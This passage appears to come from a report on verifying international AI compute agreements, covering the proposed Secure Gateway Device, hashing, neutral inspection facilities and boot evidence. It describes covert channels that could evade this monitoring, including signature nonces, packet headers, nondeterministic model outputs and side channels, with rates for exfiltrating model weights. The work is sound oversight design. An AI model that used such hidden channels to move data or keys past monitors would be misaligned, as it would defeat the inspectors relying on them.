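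The toy Schnorr signature from the discussion of threshold signing, 13 + 4 × 5 = 33, shows how this works. The 13 was supposed to be random, but a signer could use a secret message instead. An accomplice who knows the key, 5, can recover the 13 by calculating 33 − 4 × 5. Everyone else sees an ordinary valid signature. According to Simmons, the most popular signature methods could hide a couple of hundred bits by 1998.

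A chip's attestation reports could leak information in the same way. If 20,000 chips each hid 200 bits in a weekly report, they would send out 500 kilobytes a week. That is far too little for the weights of a large model, but more than enough for passwords or encryption keys. A host could read every measurement in the reports and still miss the leak, so it has reason to worry about measured boot, especially if the vendor kept copies of the chips' private keys.

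### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply similar ideas to a whole data centre. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on every link between the AI chips and the outside world. It would process traffic as follows:

1. The host's equipment removes the internet encryption, and the data enters the device in small packets.
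2. The device overwrites details in each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
3. A processor hashes the contents of the packets in groups.
4. The hashes travel to the verifier through an optical fibre, and the host gets a copy.
5. The host stores the original data, while the verifier stores only the hashes.
6. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The host sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the hashes and repeats the computations.

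The host can't rewrite its records later, because they would no longer match the verifier's hashes. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The verifier relies on the hashing processor in step 3, but the host doesn't have to trust it. A passive optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the host a copy of everything the processor sends. The host recalculates the hashes from its own data and would notice if the processor sent anything else. The simplest type of splitter is two glass fibres fused so that light from one enters both. A splitter has no circuits or firmware, so both states can inspect it much more easily than a chip.

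The hashing processor could still send a secret message by varying the time between hashes. The host therefore passes the hashes through its own equipment, which evens out the timing. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this equipment hasn't changed the hashes.

Some numbers in packet headers must be random, partly to protect connections from hijacking, and whoever chose them could use them to hide messages. If a customer working with the host used port number 5000 to mean 0 and 5001 to mean 1, 1,000 requests per second would carry about 10 megabytes of secret data into the data centre every day. The two states therefore generate the numbers together. Each chooses a number and commits to it, for example by sending a hash, before either reveals its number. The device then combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. Neither state can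 control the result as long as the other chooses at random and keeps its number secret until both have committed.

The hashes could also reveal too much. If each one covered a single word in a predictable format, the verifier could hash every word in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens (words or parts of words) in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together. There would then be far too many possible combinations to search.

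### Cost and hidden capacity

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to use relatively cheap parts and to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also estimate the cost of storage for a data centre with 100,000 AI chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. In the least efficient format, the data centre would send out 40 gigabytes per second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to store a year of output would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. At 40 gigabytes per second, an Apple IIe would receive 40,000 bytes per clock cycle, so the gateway needs modern electronics.

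The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers. Repeating a computation doesn't always give the same text, because small rounding differences can change which token the model picks. The secure facility has to tolerate some differences, and the host can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the data centre with 20,000 chips would need about 23 days.

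This leak would shrink if the facility could reproduce each answer exactly. The host would have to record its software versions, random seeds and how it grouped requests, and the facility could then repeat the work on identical hardware. Other leaks are much smaller. For example, a host with 200,000 chips could send only about one kilobit a day by pretending that hardware had failed partway through an answer.

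All these figures assume that data can leave only through the gateway, but a host might send it out by radio signals, power lines or heat. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* warns that a state could smuggle data out without using the monitored cables. Cankaya would therefore have the treaty parties watch who enters the building, what equipment they touch, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sounds.

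The Secure Gateway Device is an untested design, and Cankaya and colleagues say that it still needs practical validation and attempts by security specialists to break it. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Engineers have built and used most of the individual parts, including equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, but nobody has shown that the parts together would withstand attacks by a hostile state.

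### Where to examine the data

The gateway proves that the host kept the right records, but someone still has to check what is in them. The records may contain model weights and customers' conversations, so the host won't simply hand them over. The verifier may also need to keep its tests secret. A test for knowledge of biological weapons could contain dangerous information, and a host that knew the questions could train a model to pass.

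Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes a secure neutral data centre that both sides would oversee. Harack thinks today's confidential computing is good enough for checks on commercial models, but probably not for protecting state secrets from a great power.

Cankaya proposes a small, isolated facility inside the host's data centre with at least three computer systems, including one from the host, one from the verifier and one from a third party. The systems all receive the same data and run the same checks, and nothing leaves the facility unless their results agree. This lets the host stop the verifier's computer from sending out secrets, and lets the verifier stop the host's computer from approving a false record.

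Repeating an AI computation requires fast chips, which are too complex for either state to trust fully. Cankaya suggests that each state control these chips with a much simpler computer of its own. The simple computer gives the fast chip the inputs but not the answer the host claims to have got, so a compromised chip can't just copy that answer.

This avoids a shared processor, but it needs tight security. Cankaya notes that leaking even a few bits could matter, because the verifier's programmable computers handle the host's secrets. A computer could leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the parties would have to limit how many disagreements they tolerate. Guarding a few racks of equipment should be easier than securing every AI chip, but both states would have to agree on how the racks are guarded.

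### Combining outside monitoring with boot evidence

Outside monitoring has a practical advantage over new chip features because engineers can add it to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues also think it avoids the worst hardware security problems, since designers can build the monitoring devices for security instead of speed. Its main weakness is that inspectors have to infer what the chips did. If outside measurements could miss 10% of a data centre's work, a host with 20,000 chips could hide 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations a year, a quarter of the treaty's limit for one training run. With 200,000 chips, it could hide two and a half times that limit each year.

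The gateway is meant to stop the host from secretly taking results out of the data centre, but it doesn't directly stop the host from doing forbidden work inside. A host could train a forbidden model and keep it in the data centre until ready to abandon the treaty. To see the training itself, inspectors would need monitors on the links between chips, which carry far more data than the gateway.

Inspectors could also try to erase hidden models. In a method Cankaya describes, they fill all the machines' memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machines return every piece quickly enough, there is little room left for anything else. This could take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for the servers' drives. But the method is at an early stage, and the host could keep a copy of a model on a drive that inspectors didn't know about.

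Boot evidence can help inspectors check for work that outside monitors miss. If the firmware on the AI chips counts operations, inspectors can compare the count with the work accounted for in the gateway's records. If a chip reports 500 hours of work and the records account for only 300, inspectors need an explanation for the difference. To hide the other 200 hours, the host would have to falsify the chip's count or invent a job that passes the replay checks. Measured boot makes it harder to falsify the count by replacing the firmware, though a hidden flaw in the chip could still defeat this protection.

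Measurements would also help inspectors interpret a failed replay. A replay could fail because of cheating, a hardware fault or a different software version. Cankaya warns that treating every fault as a violation would quickly destroy an agreement. If the chip's report contains an unfamiliar firmware hash, inspectors can investigate the firmware first. If the hash is the expected one, they can repeat the job with the same firmware before accusing anyone.

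Secure boot could also protect the verifier's monitoring computers. They would be in the host's building, where staff might try to replace the computers' firmware. The verifier could hold the signing key for this firmware itself. The host wouldn't need to trust the verifier's signature, because it could check everything the computers sent out.
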